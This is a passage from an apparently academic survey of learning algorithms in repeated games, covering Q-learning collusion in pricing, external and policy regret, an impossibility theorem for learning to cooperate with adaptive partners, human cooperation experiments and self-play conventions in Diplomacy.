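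However, the sellers' learned behaviour was largely specific to one partner. When Calvano and colleagues switched exploration off and paired trained sellers with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. The new pairs then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time. The simulations are therefore weak evidence about meetings with strangers, and they included no human sellers.

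Some evidence comes from real markets. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. Machine-learning pricing tools spread among the stations after 2017, and profit margins rose only where several competitors used them. That pattern fits collusion between algorithms, although firms seldom reveal which software they use.

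Critics have objected that Q-learning is too slow to matter. At one price change every five minutes, 850,000 rounds would take about eight years, though in the simulations profits began to rise long before the strategies settled. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) addresses this objection with algorithms that use function approximation, which lets experience with one price inform the estimates for similar prices. Earlier algorithms that used a built-in economic model to learn faster had usually arrived at competitive prices. The new algorithms did not need such a model and reached collusive prices quickly enough to be commercially relevant.

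### When two Q-learners cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma

Bertrand and colleagues proved that Q-learners can escape from mutual defection. The learners remember both players' last moves and learn to play Pavlov, also known as win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. The proof applies to an unusually strict form of self-play, in which both players choose their moves from a single shared table and the algorithm updates that table using only the first player's moves and payoffs.

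The escape depends on optimistic starting values. Suppose the players begin by defecting, and the table's entry for cooperating after mutual defection starts out higher than perpetual defection is worth. Each round of mutual defection lowers the entry for defecting towards its true value, while the untried entry for cooperating stays the same. Eventually the entry for defecting falls below the entry for cooperating, and both players switch in the same round. For a while they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, because defecting still has the higher entry after mutual cooperation. Then that entry falls too, and both players end up playing Pavlov.

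If the learning rate α and exploration rate ε are small enough, the players learn a cooperative strategy with high probability, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. Bertrand and colleagues also ran simulations with a discount factor γ of 0.6, repeating each setting 100 times for 2,000 rounds. Cooperation was common when the players learned slowly and explored little, but it never emerged at ε = 0.2. A neural-network version that first trained against a random partner reached Pavlov after about 6,000 training steps. Calvano and colleagues had noticed a similar effect of optimism in their pricing game, where sellers with high starting values and no exploration colluded almost perfectly.

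The players learn to cooperate largely because they share a table. They first try cooperating in the same round, so both earn the full reward. If they had separate tables, one would usually switch earlier and receive the lowest payoff. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) shows how much such timing can matter for memoryless Q-learners that keep exploring. When the two algorithms updated at the same times, both could come to set high prices, even though neither could punish the other. With fully asynchronous updates and modest exploration, prices stayed near the competitive level.

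Learners with separate tables can still cooperate. Bertrand and colleagues cite *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023), in which learners with separate tables moved among several strategies but played Pavlov most of the time.

In most pricing simulations exploration fades to nothing, and some economists also object that the punishments are a by-product of this schedule. An algorithm in a real market would probably have to keep exploring, because demand and competitors change. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, therefore gave two prisoner's dilemma players separate tables and a fixed exploration rate. Such players never settle permanently, so Meylahn and Schäfer measured the share of 200 million rounds that the players spent in each pair of strategies. For some payoffs,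 the players used cooperative strategies most of the time.

The payoffs of the running example are unfavourable on both accounts. Suppose two players use Pavlov and one of them defects once. It gains 1 immediately. Both then defect in the next round, which costs it 1, and after that they return to cooperation. Since the loss comes a round later, it is worth only γ, which is less than 1. The defection therefore pays however patient the player is, and Pavlov is not an equilibrium. Bertrand and colleagues' theorem requires

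γ > (3 − 2)/(2 − 1) = 1,

which no discount factor satisfies. For Pavlov to work, the benefit of cooperation to the partner must be more than twice its cost, and here it is exactly twice.

Meylahn and Schäfer's condition is stricter, because they ask which of two equilibria better survives random disturbances. An equilibrium is fragile if the better move in some situation is only slightly better, since a few unlucky rounds can then reverse the order of the two moves' entries. If cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner b, and exploration is rare, the smallest margin between the two moves is 1 for always-defect and γ(b − 1) − 1 for Pavlov. Pavlov has the larger margin only if γ(b − 1) exceeds 2, so b must be more than 3. At ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.85, the threshold for b under their full formula is a little over 4.

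The formula is a heuristic, but it classified outcomes well across 13,680 combinations of payoffs and settings, scoring between 0.85 and 0.95 on a measure where always predicting the same outcome scores at most 0.5. For the running example, where b = 2, it predicts that defection will dominate at every discount factor.

Other studies also find that the outcome depends on the details of the game and the learner. Dolgopolov showed that a wide class of Q-learners always ends in one of two states in the prisoner's dilemma, and that the learning rate and the payoffs together determine whether they cooperate or defect. Vassiliades and Christodoulou (2010), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used an evolutionary algorithm to search for payoffs that encourage learners to cooperate, and quickly found some that still made the game a prisoner's dilemma. So Q-learners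 have no general tendency to defect, but a designer who knows only that the game is a prisoner's dilemma cannot count on them to cooperate.

### External regret

A regret minimiser asks after each round what its other moves would have earned. External regret is the average amount by which the best fixed action would have beaten the learner if the partner's moves had stayed exactly as they were. Over T rounds, with aₜ and bₜ for the two players' moves and u for the learner's payoff, it is

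max over a of (1/T) Σ [ u(a, bₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ) ].

An algorithm has no regret, in the technical sense, if this quantity falls to zero or below as T grows, whatever the partner does.

In the running example, external regret equals the share of rounds in which the learner cooperated. The proof takes two lines:

1. Whatever the partner did in a given round, defecting would have paid the learner 1 more than cooperating.
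2. Against the same partner moves, always defecting would therefore have earned 1 more in each round where the learner cooperated and the same in every other round.

If the learner cooperated in k of T rounds, its external regret is k/T. The regret vanishes only if the share of rounds in which the learner cooperates goes to zero.

That can happen quickly with multiplicative weights, a standard method with this guarantee. The algorithm gives each move a weight and chooses moves in proportion to their weights. After every round, it multiplies each weight by e raised to η times what that move would have earned, where the constant η sets the speed of learning. Since defection would always have earned 1 more, the odds of defecting grow by a factor of e^η per round, whatever the partner does. With equal starting weights and η = 0.1, the probability of cooperating falls below 1% within 50 rounds,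 and the algorithm cooperates only about seven times on average, even if the game never ends.

Against tit-for-tat, this learner earns about 109 points in 100 rounds, whereas steady cooperation would have earned 200. In the long run, its average payoff falls to 1 point per round when it could have earned 2. Its external regret still falls to zero, so it has no room to improve by the measure it uses.

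The guarantee is more useful in zero-sum games. An algorithm with no external regret earns, on average, at least its maximin value. That is a good result against a competent opponent in poker, but it is only 1 per round in the prisoner's dilemma. Regret minimisation is therefore central to the strongest poker programs, but regret minimisers did poorly when Crandall and colleagues compared 25 algorithms for repeated games.

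Chicken has the same problem. With the payoffs given earlier, players who both yield in every round get 0.84 each per round, but either would have got 1 by holding firm against the same moves. Each therefore has an external regret of 0.16 per round, so two no-regret learners cannot stay at this outcome, which is the Nash bargaining solution. But in the stag hunt, two players who always hunt stag have no external regret, because neither could have done better with a different move. Minimising external regret rules out only cooperation that depends on the partner's future reactions.

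### Policy regret

Policy regret corrects the comparison by asking what another strategy would have earned if the partner had reacted to it from the start. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, call their version adaptive regret, and note that Dekel and co-authors had defined a related measure in 2012. For a learner with strategy π, a partner with strategy σ and a set E of alternative strategies, it is

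max over e in E of V(e, σ) − V(π, σ),

where V is the long-run average payoff. The partner's strategy σ is the same in both terms, but the partner's moves can differ.

Let E contain always-cooperate and always-defect. Against tit-for-tat, the two measures rank them in opposite orders:

| Learner's behaviour | Average payoff | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2 | 1 | 0 |
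| Always defects | 1 | 0 | 1 |

External regret compares the cooperator with a player who gets 3 in every round by exploiting a partner who keeps cooperating regardless. A player could exploit tit-for-tat this way only once. Policy regret uses the 1 per round that constant defection earns against tit-for-tat, so it includes the defector's loss of 1 per round compared with cooperating. If the partner's moves do not depend on the learner's, the two measures agree, and defecting is the right choice on both.

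To reduce policy regret, a learner has to try a strategy for long enough to see how its partner reacts. Suppose it alternates between blocks of m rounds of cooperation and m rounds of defection against a tit-for-tat partner. In a cooperative block, the learner gets a payoff of 0 in the first round, because the partner is still answering the last defection, and 2 in each later round, for a total of 2(m − 1). In a block of defection, it gets 3 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of m + 2. When m = 1, defection appears better by 3 to 0. The totals are equal when m = 4, and cooperation correctly appears better when m is 5 or more.

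Loftin and Oliehoek describe an algorithm by de Farias and Megiddo that evaluates whole strategies in this way over increasingly long stretches of play. It can remove policy regret if the partner is flexible, roughly meaning that a long enough trial of a strategy reveals its long-run payoff, whatever happened before the trial. Tit-for-tat meets this condition because its moves depend only on the previous round. Many partners who are also learning do not, and Loftin and Oliehoek prove that no algorithm can remove policy regret against all of them.

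## Partners who adapt while the algorithm learns

Whatever a learner finds out about a fixed partner such as tit-for-tat stays true. This is not so with a partner who is also learning. Suppose two gradient learners, A and B, play a batch of games, update their strategies and play again:

1. A plays against B's current strategy and estimates which changes to its own strategy would have raised its payoff.
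2. A makes those changes. B changes its strategy too, based on how A played in the same batch.
3. A's new strategy meets B's new strategy, a combination that neither learner has tested.
4. B's next update responds to A's new strategy, so the change A made in step 2 alters the partner A will face later.

This non-stationarity causes two errors. A acts on estimates that are already out of date, and it doesn't account for how its own updates change B's strategy. Smaller updates reduce the first error, because B changes less between A's estimate and A's next game. They don't remove the second, because many small changes by A can shift B's strategy as much as one large change. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, adds that a learner's environment is no longer Markovian when its partner adapts, meaning that the current situation does not contain everything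 needed to predict the next one. B's behaviour also depends on all the earlier games that shaped its strategy.

### How reciprocity unravels

Two learners can stop cooperating this way even if they start out reciprocal. In the running example, suppose A and B each cooperate with probability 0.95 after the other cooperated and 0.05 after the other defected. Each player's responsiveness is 0.9, well above the threshold of about 1/2 at which cooperating with that player gives a higher payoff than defecting. But they cooperate only half the time in the long run, because each accidental defection starts a run of retaliation that lasts until someone accidentally cooperates. The table shows what happens if they take turns switching to a better reply.

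| Change | A's average payoff | B's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both start nearly reciprocal | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A switches to always cooperating | 1.9 | 2.05 |
| B switches to always defecting | 0 | 3 |
| A switches to always defecting | 1 | 1 |

Each switch raises the payoff of the player who makes it, but both players end up with less than they had at the start. Cooperating unconditionally raises A's payoff because A no longer provokes retaliation, but it also removes B's reason to cooperate.

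Hutter's simulations show a decline of this kind. They use a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 40, 30, 10 and 0, in which the players can see each other's policies. Each player can predict the other's move and respond to the prediction. To keep them from predicting each other's predictions forever, each must ignore its prediction at least one time in 1,000. A strategy consists of four probabilities: how often the player uses its prediction, and how often it cooperates when it predicts cooperation, when it predicts defection, and when it makes no prediction. Hutter set the probability of cooperating with a predicted defector to about 5% and the other three to about 95%.

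Over 100 runs, pairs of naive learners cooperated at high rates at first, but began to cooperate less after a few hundred updates. They had started using their predictions less often, which weakened the reward for cooperating. They then also became less likely to cooperate when they predicted that their partner would. Pairs that used LOLA, the rule that anticipates the partner's learning, kept cooperating for all 1,000 updates.

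Responding to a predicted move is like responding to a previous one, but the players in this game receive only one payoff and share no history. Hutter also ran LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but not from this nearly reciprocal start, so the decline is only indirect evidence about repeated play.

In the repeated game, gradient learners cannot jump straight to unconditional cooperation, so they reach lasting cooperation less directly than the table suggests. As before, p and q are the probabilities of cooperating after cooperation and after defection. Since both players' responsiveness is above 1/2, both raise p and q. If they are identical and take small steps, (1 − p)² + q² stays constant as they learn, so p reaches 1 when q is only about 0.07. From then on they cooperate in every round. Since neither sees a defection, q stops changing and cooperation lasts.

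Occasional mistakes remove this protection. Wolfe and Plotkin studied learners whose every move has a small chance of going wrong, with the same ratio of cost to benefit as in the running example. Forgiving a partner's accidental defections raises a learner's payoff, so q rises until p − q falls to 1/2. Each player then cooperates almost always after cooperation and about half the time after defection, a strategy known as generous tit-for-tat. The players still cooperate nearly all the time, but each now receives the same payoff whatever it does, so it has no incentive to keep its strategy.

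If responsiveness falls below the threshold, both players gain by cooperating less. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that identical learners that drop below it never return to generous tit-for-tat, provided their updates are not too large. In one simulation with 250 identical learners, raising everyone's q by a millionth led them all to mutual defection. A single pair of learners whose updates contained small random errors also ended up defecting. Learners that estimate their gradients from actual play always make such errors.

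Most pairs never become reciprocal. McAvoy and colleagues simulated 100,000 pairs of selfish learners with the costs and benefits of the running example. Each learner started with a random strategy for responding to the previous round, and switched to a slightly different strategy whenever it paid more against the partner's current one. About 6% of the pairs reached mutual cooperation, and the great majority ended in mutual defection.

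Cooperation can recover in larger groups if some members learn slowly. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 gradient learners, each adjusting its strategy to raise its average payoff against the whole population. The learners ended up defecting when they all learned at the same rate, but moved close to generous tit-for-tat when their rates varied from 0.01 to 0.39. The fast learners soon stopped forgiving defection, but the population, unlike a single pair, still had many slow learners that answered cooperation with cooperation. This eventually made it worthwhile for the others to cooperate again. After random disturbances, populations with varied rates recovered in all 500 simulations, and those with a uniform rate recovered in none.

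### A first move that cannot be undone

All these learners ignore their influence on the partner. An algorithm avoids that mistake if it tries to minimise policy regret, which takes into account how the partner would have reacted to a different strategy. Loftin and Oliehoek asked whether any such algorithm could learn to cooperate with every adaptive partner. They begin with a small game in which the learner has two moves and the partner three. The entries are the learner's payoffs.

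| | Partner plays X | Partner plays Y | Partner plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner plays X | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Learner plays Y | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The learner may face either of two grim-trigger partners. One plays X until the learner first plays Y, then plays Z forever. The other plays Y until the learner first plays X, then plays Z forever. A learner that knew which partner it had could earn 2 in every round. But the learner has to make its first move before seeing its partner play, and either move permanently loses the cooperation of one of the partners.

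The best the algorithm can do against both partners is to pick X or Y at random and stay with it. It then has an even chance of averaging 2 or 1, for an expected average of 3/2, so its policy regret is 1/2 however long the game lasts. Loftin and Oliehoek argue that partners who never forgive are plausible even where both sides want to cooperate, because an agent might reasonably fall back on a safe option, such as Z here, if its partner at first behaves unexpectedly.

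### Flexible and open-ended partners

The obvious remedy is to consider only forgiving partners, and Loftin and Oliehoek define two degrees of forgiveness. Both definitions start from a set of alternative strategies the learner might follow. Here, each alternative is to always make one particular move.

For a flexible partner, each alternative e has a long-run average payoff μ, and after any history the average payoff over a trial of s rounds differs from μ by an expected amount of at most

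c / sʳ,

where c and r are constants and r is greater than 1/4. The same trial length is therefore enough after every history. If a learner in the running example begins to cooperate in every round with tit-for-tat, only the first round can pay less than 2, so the average over s rounds is off by at most 2/s.

Fictitious play can fail the condition even when both players want the same thing. Suppose both players receive the payoffs in the table above, and the partner makes the best reply to how often the learner has played each action. If the learner plays X for 1,000 rounds and then tries Y, the partner keeps playing X until the learner has played Y as often as X. The learner earns nothing for about 1,000 rounds, although Y will eventually pay 2 per round. After a trial of 100 rounds, Y would look worthless. No fixed trial length is enough, because a longer history of X would require a longer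 trial.

An open-ended partner, who eventually forgives any mistake, satisfies a weaker condition. Each alternative's long-run average payoff must be the same whatever the history of play, but there is no limit on how long this average takes to emerge.

| Partner | Does every history lead to the same long-run payoff? (open-ended) | Is one trial length enough after every history? (flexible) |
|---|---|---|
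| Tit-for-tat | Yes | Yes |
| Fictitious play, with shared payoffs | Yes | Not always |
| Grim trigger | No | No |

An algorithm by Poland and Hutter, like de Farias and Megiddo's, can eliminate policy regret against flexible partners. It also works when partners require longer trials as the history grows, as long as the required length grows more slowly than the fourth root of the number of rounds played. A partner using fictitious play can exceed this limit, because it can require a trial as long as the entire history.

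### The impossibility theorem

Loftin and Oliehoek prove that forgiveness without a time limit is not enough. If the players have N moves each, with N at least 3, there is a game with payoffs between 0 and 1 in which every learning algorithm has some open-ended partner against whom its policy regret is at least

½ [ (N − 2)/N − δ ]²,

where δ is a positive number that can be as small as one likes. As δ goes to 0, this bound approaches 1/18 for three moves and 0.32 for ten. With very many moves it approaches 1/2, half of the largest payoff available.

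The proof uses a pure coordination game. Each player picks one of N moves, and both receive a payoff of 1 if the moves match and 0 if they don't. The algorithm's partner plays at random at first, and what the partner does next depends on whether the algorithm ever settles on one move.

Suppose the learner does settle. Then by some round it has almost certainly done so, and it chooses at least one of its N moves no more than 1/N of the time. The partner plays at random until that round, then rewards only one such unlikely move. Whenever the learner plays that move, the partner repeats it in the next round, and otherwise the partner keeps playing at random. The learner has probably settled on something else, so it matches the partner in only one round in N. With ten moves, it averages at most about 0.2, whereas it would have earned 1 by always playing the rewarded move.

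An algorithm that never stops switching has the opposite problem. A partner who knows the algorithm can calculate how long it will probably stay with its current move, play at random for that long, and only then begin to match. By then the algorithm has nearly always switched, so the partner calculates again. The partner makes each calculation more cautious than the last, so that the total chance of the algorithm ever staying with a move longer than calculated is below δ. With ten moves, the algorithm averages about 0.1, although it could have earned 1 in the long run by staying with any one move.

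Some algorithms settle in some runs and keep switching in others. Let g be the probability that the algorithm never settles when its partner plays at random. The partner who rewards one unlikely move then causes a regret of at least (N − 2)/N − g, and the partner who outwaits the algorithm causes at least g(N − 1)/N, ignoring δ. A low g makes the algorithm vulnerable to the first partner, and a high g makes it vulnerable to the second. With ten moves (N = 10), even the value of g that best balances these risks leaves a regret of about 0.38. The simpler published formula gives a lower figure of 0.32.

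### How much the theorem rules out

The game is pure coordination, so the theorem shows that learning to cooperate can fail without any conflict of interest. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, the learner cannot gain by exploiting its partner, and it has exact information about its own payoffs. But it can learn how the partner will eventually respond to a strategy only by following that strategy for long enough.

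The partner is a worst case, though. Loftin and Oliehoek choose it after the algorithm is fixed, knowing exactly how the algorithm works, so the theorem allows a different partner for each algorithm. For example, a learner that stayed with one move would do very well against the partner who outwaits a learner that keeps switching. The theorem also doesn't require the partner to have any reason for its behaviour. If the partner shared the learner's payoffs, it would lose as much as the learner by behaving this way.

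Such a partner may even be impossible to program. To outwait an algorithm that might settle, the partner has to work out when it will next switch, and that calculation may never finish. But the calculation always finishes if the algorithm is certain never to settle. The algorithms of de Farias and Megiddo and of Poland and Hutter never settle, so an ordinary computer program could defeat them. Whether some computable algorithm can do well against every computable open-ended partner remains an open question.

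The theorem also concerns average payoffs over an infinite game, where losses during any finite period do not affect the average. It therefore does not show how well an algorithm can do in 50 rounds. A short game is not necessarily easier, since a learner has less time to test anything and cannot make up for the payoffs it loses while testing.

### Assuming that partners adapt for a reason

Loftin and Oliehoek suggest ruling out senseless partners by assuming that people and programs adapt rationally. In one version of this assumption, a partner would adopt a strategy that reacts to the learner only if it expected to do better than with any simpler strategy. In the game with moves X, Y and Z, a partner who is certain that the learner will always play X has no reason to use a grim trigger, because always playing X earns the same and is simpler. If the partner thinks the learner is equally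 likely to always play X or always play Y, some form of adaptation makes sense.

The other version limits how many steps of reasoning a partner performs. Level-0 players use fixed strategies, level-1 players adapt to fixed strategies, and players at each higher level respond to those below. Loftin and Oliehoek left the search for algorithms that succeed under either assumption to later work.

Follow-up work has shown that rationality alone does not solve the problem. In *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems*, Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek (2023) define a group of agents as socially intelligent if each keeps its regret low against any partner and any two members do about as well together as in some efficient equilibrium of the single-round game. They construct such agents from a shared convention, which each agent follows while its regret stays low. If its regret gets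 too high, the agent switches permanently to a standard regret-minimising method.

However, an outsider may not know the convention. A group could begin every game with a secret sequence of moves and refuse to cooperate with anyone who gets it wrong. The definition allows this because refusing is compatible with low regret.

*On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) turned this idea into a proof for games of fixed length in which players do not know each other's payoffs. Members of the group signal their payoffs to each other in the opening rounds. If there are two moves and the signal takes five rounds, an outsider with no prior information gets the signal wrong with probability 31/32, and the partner may then never cooperate.

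Watching members of the group play each other helps the learner. The paper proposes that the learner imitate a member long enough to establish a good pattern of play, then commit to a suitable fixed strategy. Because the partner keeps its regret low, it will either continue the pattern or switch to something it likes at least as well. The learner needs to imitate only the opening, which matters because the number of possible histories quadruples every round when each player has two moves. The guarantee covers the partner's payoff, which the paper uses as its measure of success, but does not directly cover the learner's.

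Neither paper shows how to achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Both papers define low regret as low external regret or something weaker, and they measure efficiency against an equilibrium of a single round. In the prisoner's dilemma the only such equilibrium is mutual defection, so two agents who always defect count as socially intelligent. The results are more useful in games such as the stag hunt, where cooperation is an equilibrium and the players only need to coordinate on it.

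### People as adaptive partners

People do not calculate when an algorithm will next change its strategy and wait until then, so the partners in the impossibility proof are a poor model of them. Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek also doubt that most people use regret-minimising algorithms. They think it is more realistic to assume that people form an impression of how a partner behaves and respond to that. A person whose impression rests on the whole history, as in fictitious play, could take a long time to notice that an algorithm has changed its strategy, but a short trial of the new strategy would be enough if the impression rests on the last few rounds.

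McAvoy and colleagues re-analysed an experiment that shows how much people can change their behaviour within one session. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a computer program without knowing that it was one. Some faced a generous program and others an extortionate one that claimed a larger share of the gains. Neither program changed its strategy, and against either one a participant earned the most by cooperating in every round. In the first three rounds, participants in both groups cooperated about 31% of the time. By the last three rounds, the rate had risen to 85% against the generous program but only to 33% against the extortionate one.

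An algorithm that estimated its partners' strategies from those first three rounds would have reached nearly the same estimate for both groups, and would later have been badly wrong about one of them. The groups came to behave differently because of how the program had played. These data show people adapting to a fixed partner, which is easier than adapting to one that is also changing. If an algorithm tries a new strategy every few rounds, a person may still be reacting to the previous one, and the algorithm will wrongly attribute that reaction to the new strategy.

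## Many equilibria and no agreed way to choose

If two learners reach an equilibrium, it may be a poor one, because the folk theorem shows that repeated games can have many equilibria. The table lists five equilibria of the running example at γ = 0.9. In each, the players follow a fixed pattern, and any departure from it triggers permanent defection.

| Pattern | Player 1's average payoff | Player 2's average payoff |
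|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| The players take turns exploiting each other | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Both cooperate in every fifth round and otherwise defect | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Player 1 always cooperates, player 2 defects in every third round | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| Both always defect | 1 | 1 |

In every row, each player is maximising its payoff given what the other does. Maximising payoff therefore gives a learner no reason to leave the bottom row once it is there, and no guidance at the start about which row to aim for. The players also rank the rows differently, since player 1 does best when both always cooperate and player 2 does best in the lopsided pattern.

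Players who expect different patterns can end up worse off than under either one. Suppose player 1 expects steady cooperation, while player 2 expects to defect in every third round. Either pattern would last if both players expected it. Instead, they cooperate twice, and then player 2 defects. Player 1 responds with permanent defection, and player 2 soon does the same.

### How sure a player must be before cooperating

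Economists often simplify this problem to a choice between grim trigger and always-defect. Suppose a player believes that the partner plays grim trigger with probability β and always-defect otherwise. Choosing grim trigger instead of always-defect has these effects:

- In the first round it costs the player 1, whichever strategy the partner has chosen (2 instead of 3, or 0 instead of 1).
- If the partner plays grim trigger, it gains the player 1 in every later round (2 instead of 1), which is worth γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ).
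- If the partner always defects, it makes no difference after the first round, because the player gets 1 per round either way.

Grim trigger is therefore the better choice if βγ/(1 − γ) is greater than 1, that is, if

β > (1 − γ)/γ.

| Discount factor γ | Belief needed to risk cooperating |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 67% |
| 0.75 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 11% |
| 0.96 | 4% |

The same belief threshold applies to tit-for-tat, because it makes the same moves as grim trigger against itself and against always-defect. At γ = 0.6, cooperation is an equilibrium, but a player who thinks there is a 50% chance that the partner will reciprocate should still defect. Game theorists call cooperation risk dominant if it is the better choice given that belief. In the running example, this requires γ above 2/3.

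At γ = 0.96, even a 4% chance of meeting grim trigger justifies cooperating, because the later gain from cooperating with such a partner is 24 times the initial loss. Yet the naive gradient learners that Foerster and colleagues trained at this discount factor nearly all learned to defect. These learners start with random strategies that barely respond to the other player's moves and change them in small steps, so they never choose between grim trigger and always-defect. The low threshold for cooperating helps a player who is already considering reciprocity, but it does not lead a gradient learner to discover it.

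### What people do

People usually do have reciprocity in mind, and their behaviour follows the belief threshold fairly closely. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 participants from 15 papers, covering 32 combinations of payoffs and discount factors. After each round, the repeated games continued with probability γ. Each participant played at least seven games, usually with a new partner each time.

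With payoffs equivalent to those of the running example, 40% of participants cooperated in the first round of their seventh game at γ = 0.75, and 70% did at γ = 0.9. One experiment at γ = 0.75 lowered the payoff for cooperating with a defector from 0 to the equivalent of −7 and kept the other payoffs equivalent to the example's. Mutual cooperation was still an equilibrium, because the condition for this does not depend on that payoff. But the belief threshold rose from 33% to 80%, and none of the 20 participants cooperated in the first round of their seventh game.

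Experience makes people more sensitive to the risk of cooperating. In their first game, 54% of participants cooperated in the opening round when cooperation was risk dominant and 36% when it was not. By the fifteenth game, the figures were 63% and 20%. Where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, it was about as rare as in games with a single round. Risk dominance did not guarantee that most people would cooperate, and cooperation rates were high only where the belief threshold was very low.

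*Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Vespa, Weidman and Wilson, 2021) used the later games of 996 participants in the same collection to estimate how cooperation varies with the threshold. The table gives three of these estimates and the discount factor that produces each threshold in the running example.

| Belief threshold | γ in the running example | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in later rounds |
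|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.96 | 85% | 87% |
| 33% | 0.75 | 50% | 37% |
| 69% | 0.59 | 24% | 16% |

They then ran their own experiment with students, using payoffs of $29, $20, $11 and $2 (the running example's payoffs multiplied by 9, plus 2). At γ = 0.75, pairs of students cooperated in 50.3% of first rounds and 45% of later ones, close to the estimates.

A second group of students faced the same payoffs in groups of four, where a player benefited only if all three others cooperated. If the others decide independently, cooperating is now worthwhile only if a player thinks each of them is at least 69% likely to cooperate. First-round cooperation fell to 3.5%, and later cooperation to under 1%. Other groups of four had a much lower cost of cooperating, which brought the threshold back to 33%. They cooperated in 41% of later rounds, about as often as the pairs, but their first-round rate of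 79% was much higher than the pairs'. The threshold therefore predicts lasting cooperation better than it predicts first moves.

The experiment also tested whether uncertainty about the others was the cause. When groups of four with the original high cost could exchange messages before the game, 95% of first-round moves and 80% of later ones were cooperative. Messages did not help when Vespa and colleagues shortened the expected length of the game until cooperation was barely an equilibrium. Talking does not remove all doubt, however. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) found that people cooperate more after communicating, but how often they do so still depends on the payoff for cooperating with a defector.

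Other researchers have asked participants directly what they expect. *Beliefs, Learning, and Personality in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gill and Rosokha, 2024) reports that beliefs about other people's strategies strongly predict cooperation and become more accurate with experience. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2024) reports that these beliefs vary widely between people and largely explain which strategy each person uses. It also reports that people start out slightly too pessimistic about their partners in games without a known end.

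People differ in their strategies as well. In one session, 22 people played with the running example's payoffs at γ = 0.75. An estimated 40% used tit-for-tat, 21% used grim trigger and 30% always defected. The other 9% used a version of tit-for-tat that starts by defecting. An algorithm given these proportions would begin by cooperating, because the combined share using tit-for-tat or grim trigger, 61%, is well above the threshold of 33%. But it could not determine its partner's strategy in advance.

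Dal Bó and Fréchette also found that people were 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their previous partner had done so, even though the new partner was usually someone else. If a group's beliefs are close to the threshold, a few early encounters can therefore push it towards cooperation or defection. The participants in these experiments were playing with other people, and they may not expect the same behaviour from a program.

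### When the players want different equilibria

In the choice between grim trigger and always-defect, both players prefer the same equilibrium and only doubt each other. In Chicken they want different ones. With the payoffs given earlier, a game of 50 rounds could go as follows:

| Course of the game | Player 1's total | Player 2's total |
|---|---|---|
| Both always yield | 42 | 42 |
| Player 1 holds firm and player 2 always yields | 50 | 16.5 |
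| Both hold firm for 20 rounds, then both yield | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| Both always hold firm | 0 | 0 |

A player who always holds firm earns more than it would if both always yielded, but only if the partner starts yielding by the eighth round. Once the partner has shown that it will hold firm too, a player who yields gets 0.33 a round while the partner gets 1. A player who expects the partner to give in eventually would rather earn nothing for up to 33 rounds than yield from the start. If both players reason this way, each earns 0.84 less in every round they wait than if both had yielded.

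Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues observed such a standoff between two copies of S++, an algorithm that switches among ready-made strategies. Each copy began by trying to make the other yield, and they sometimes took more than 50 rounds to settle on yielding together. They did well in the long run, but a human partner might have quit by then.

Less stubborn learners can fail because they are too alike. Suppose two copies of an algorithm each make the best single-round reply to the other's last move. If both hold firm in one round, both yield in the next, then both hold firm again, and so on forever. They average 0.42 each, half of what they would get if both always yielded. Either copy would settle on one move at once with a partner that never changed its own.

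Taking turns can resolve such conflicts, but then the players have to agree on whose turn it is. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also used Shapley's game, a variation on rock, paper, scissors in which the winner of a round gets 1 and the loser gets 0. If both choose the same move, both get 0. The only equilibrium of a single round is for both to play at random, which earns each 1/3 on average. If they alternate between winning and losing, each averages 1/2.

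Each player can win in three different combinations of moves, and either player can go first. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 ways to alternate between one winning combination for each player, and the payoffs give no reason to prefer one over another. Each way also requires one player to accept 0 in a round and trust the other to do the same in the next. Most learning algorithms never settle into a stable pattern of play in this game. During the first 50 rounds, S++ had a smaller advantage over people here than in the prisoner's dilemma.

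### Self-play can find a convention that nobody else uses

Letting an algorithm practise against copies of itself may not solve the problem, because the copies may well learn to coordinate on a convention that other players don't share.

The clearest evidence comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres. Only one player can win outright, but hardly anyone gets far without temporary allies. All players submit orders at the same time. One player's unit can support another's attack, but only if the support order matches the attack exactly, so allies have to agree on who attacks where. In the no-press version, players cannot send messages and have to work this out from each other's moves. Players face the same difficulty of choosing among conventions as in two-player repeated games, although Diplomacy is not such a game and its total score is fixed.

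Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA through self-play, using no data from human games. On each turn, DORA generates a set of promising orders for every player, estimates the outcome of each combination and computes an approximate equilibrium among them. It then trains its neural networks on the results. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, which is purely competitive, DORA beat top human players with an average score of 78%, adjusted for luck.

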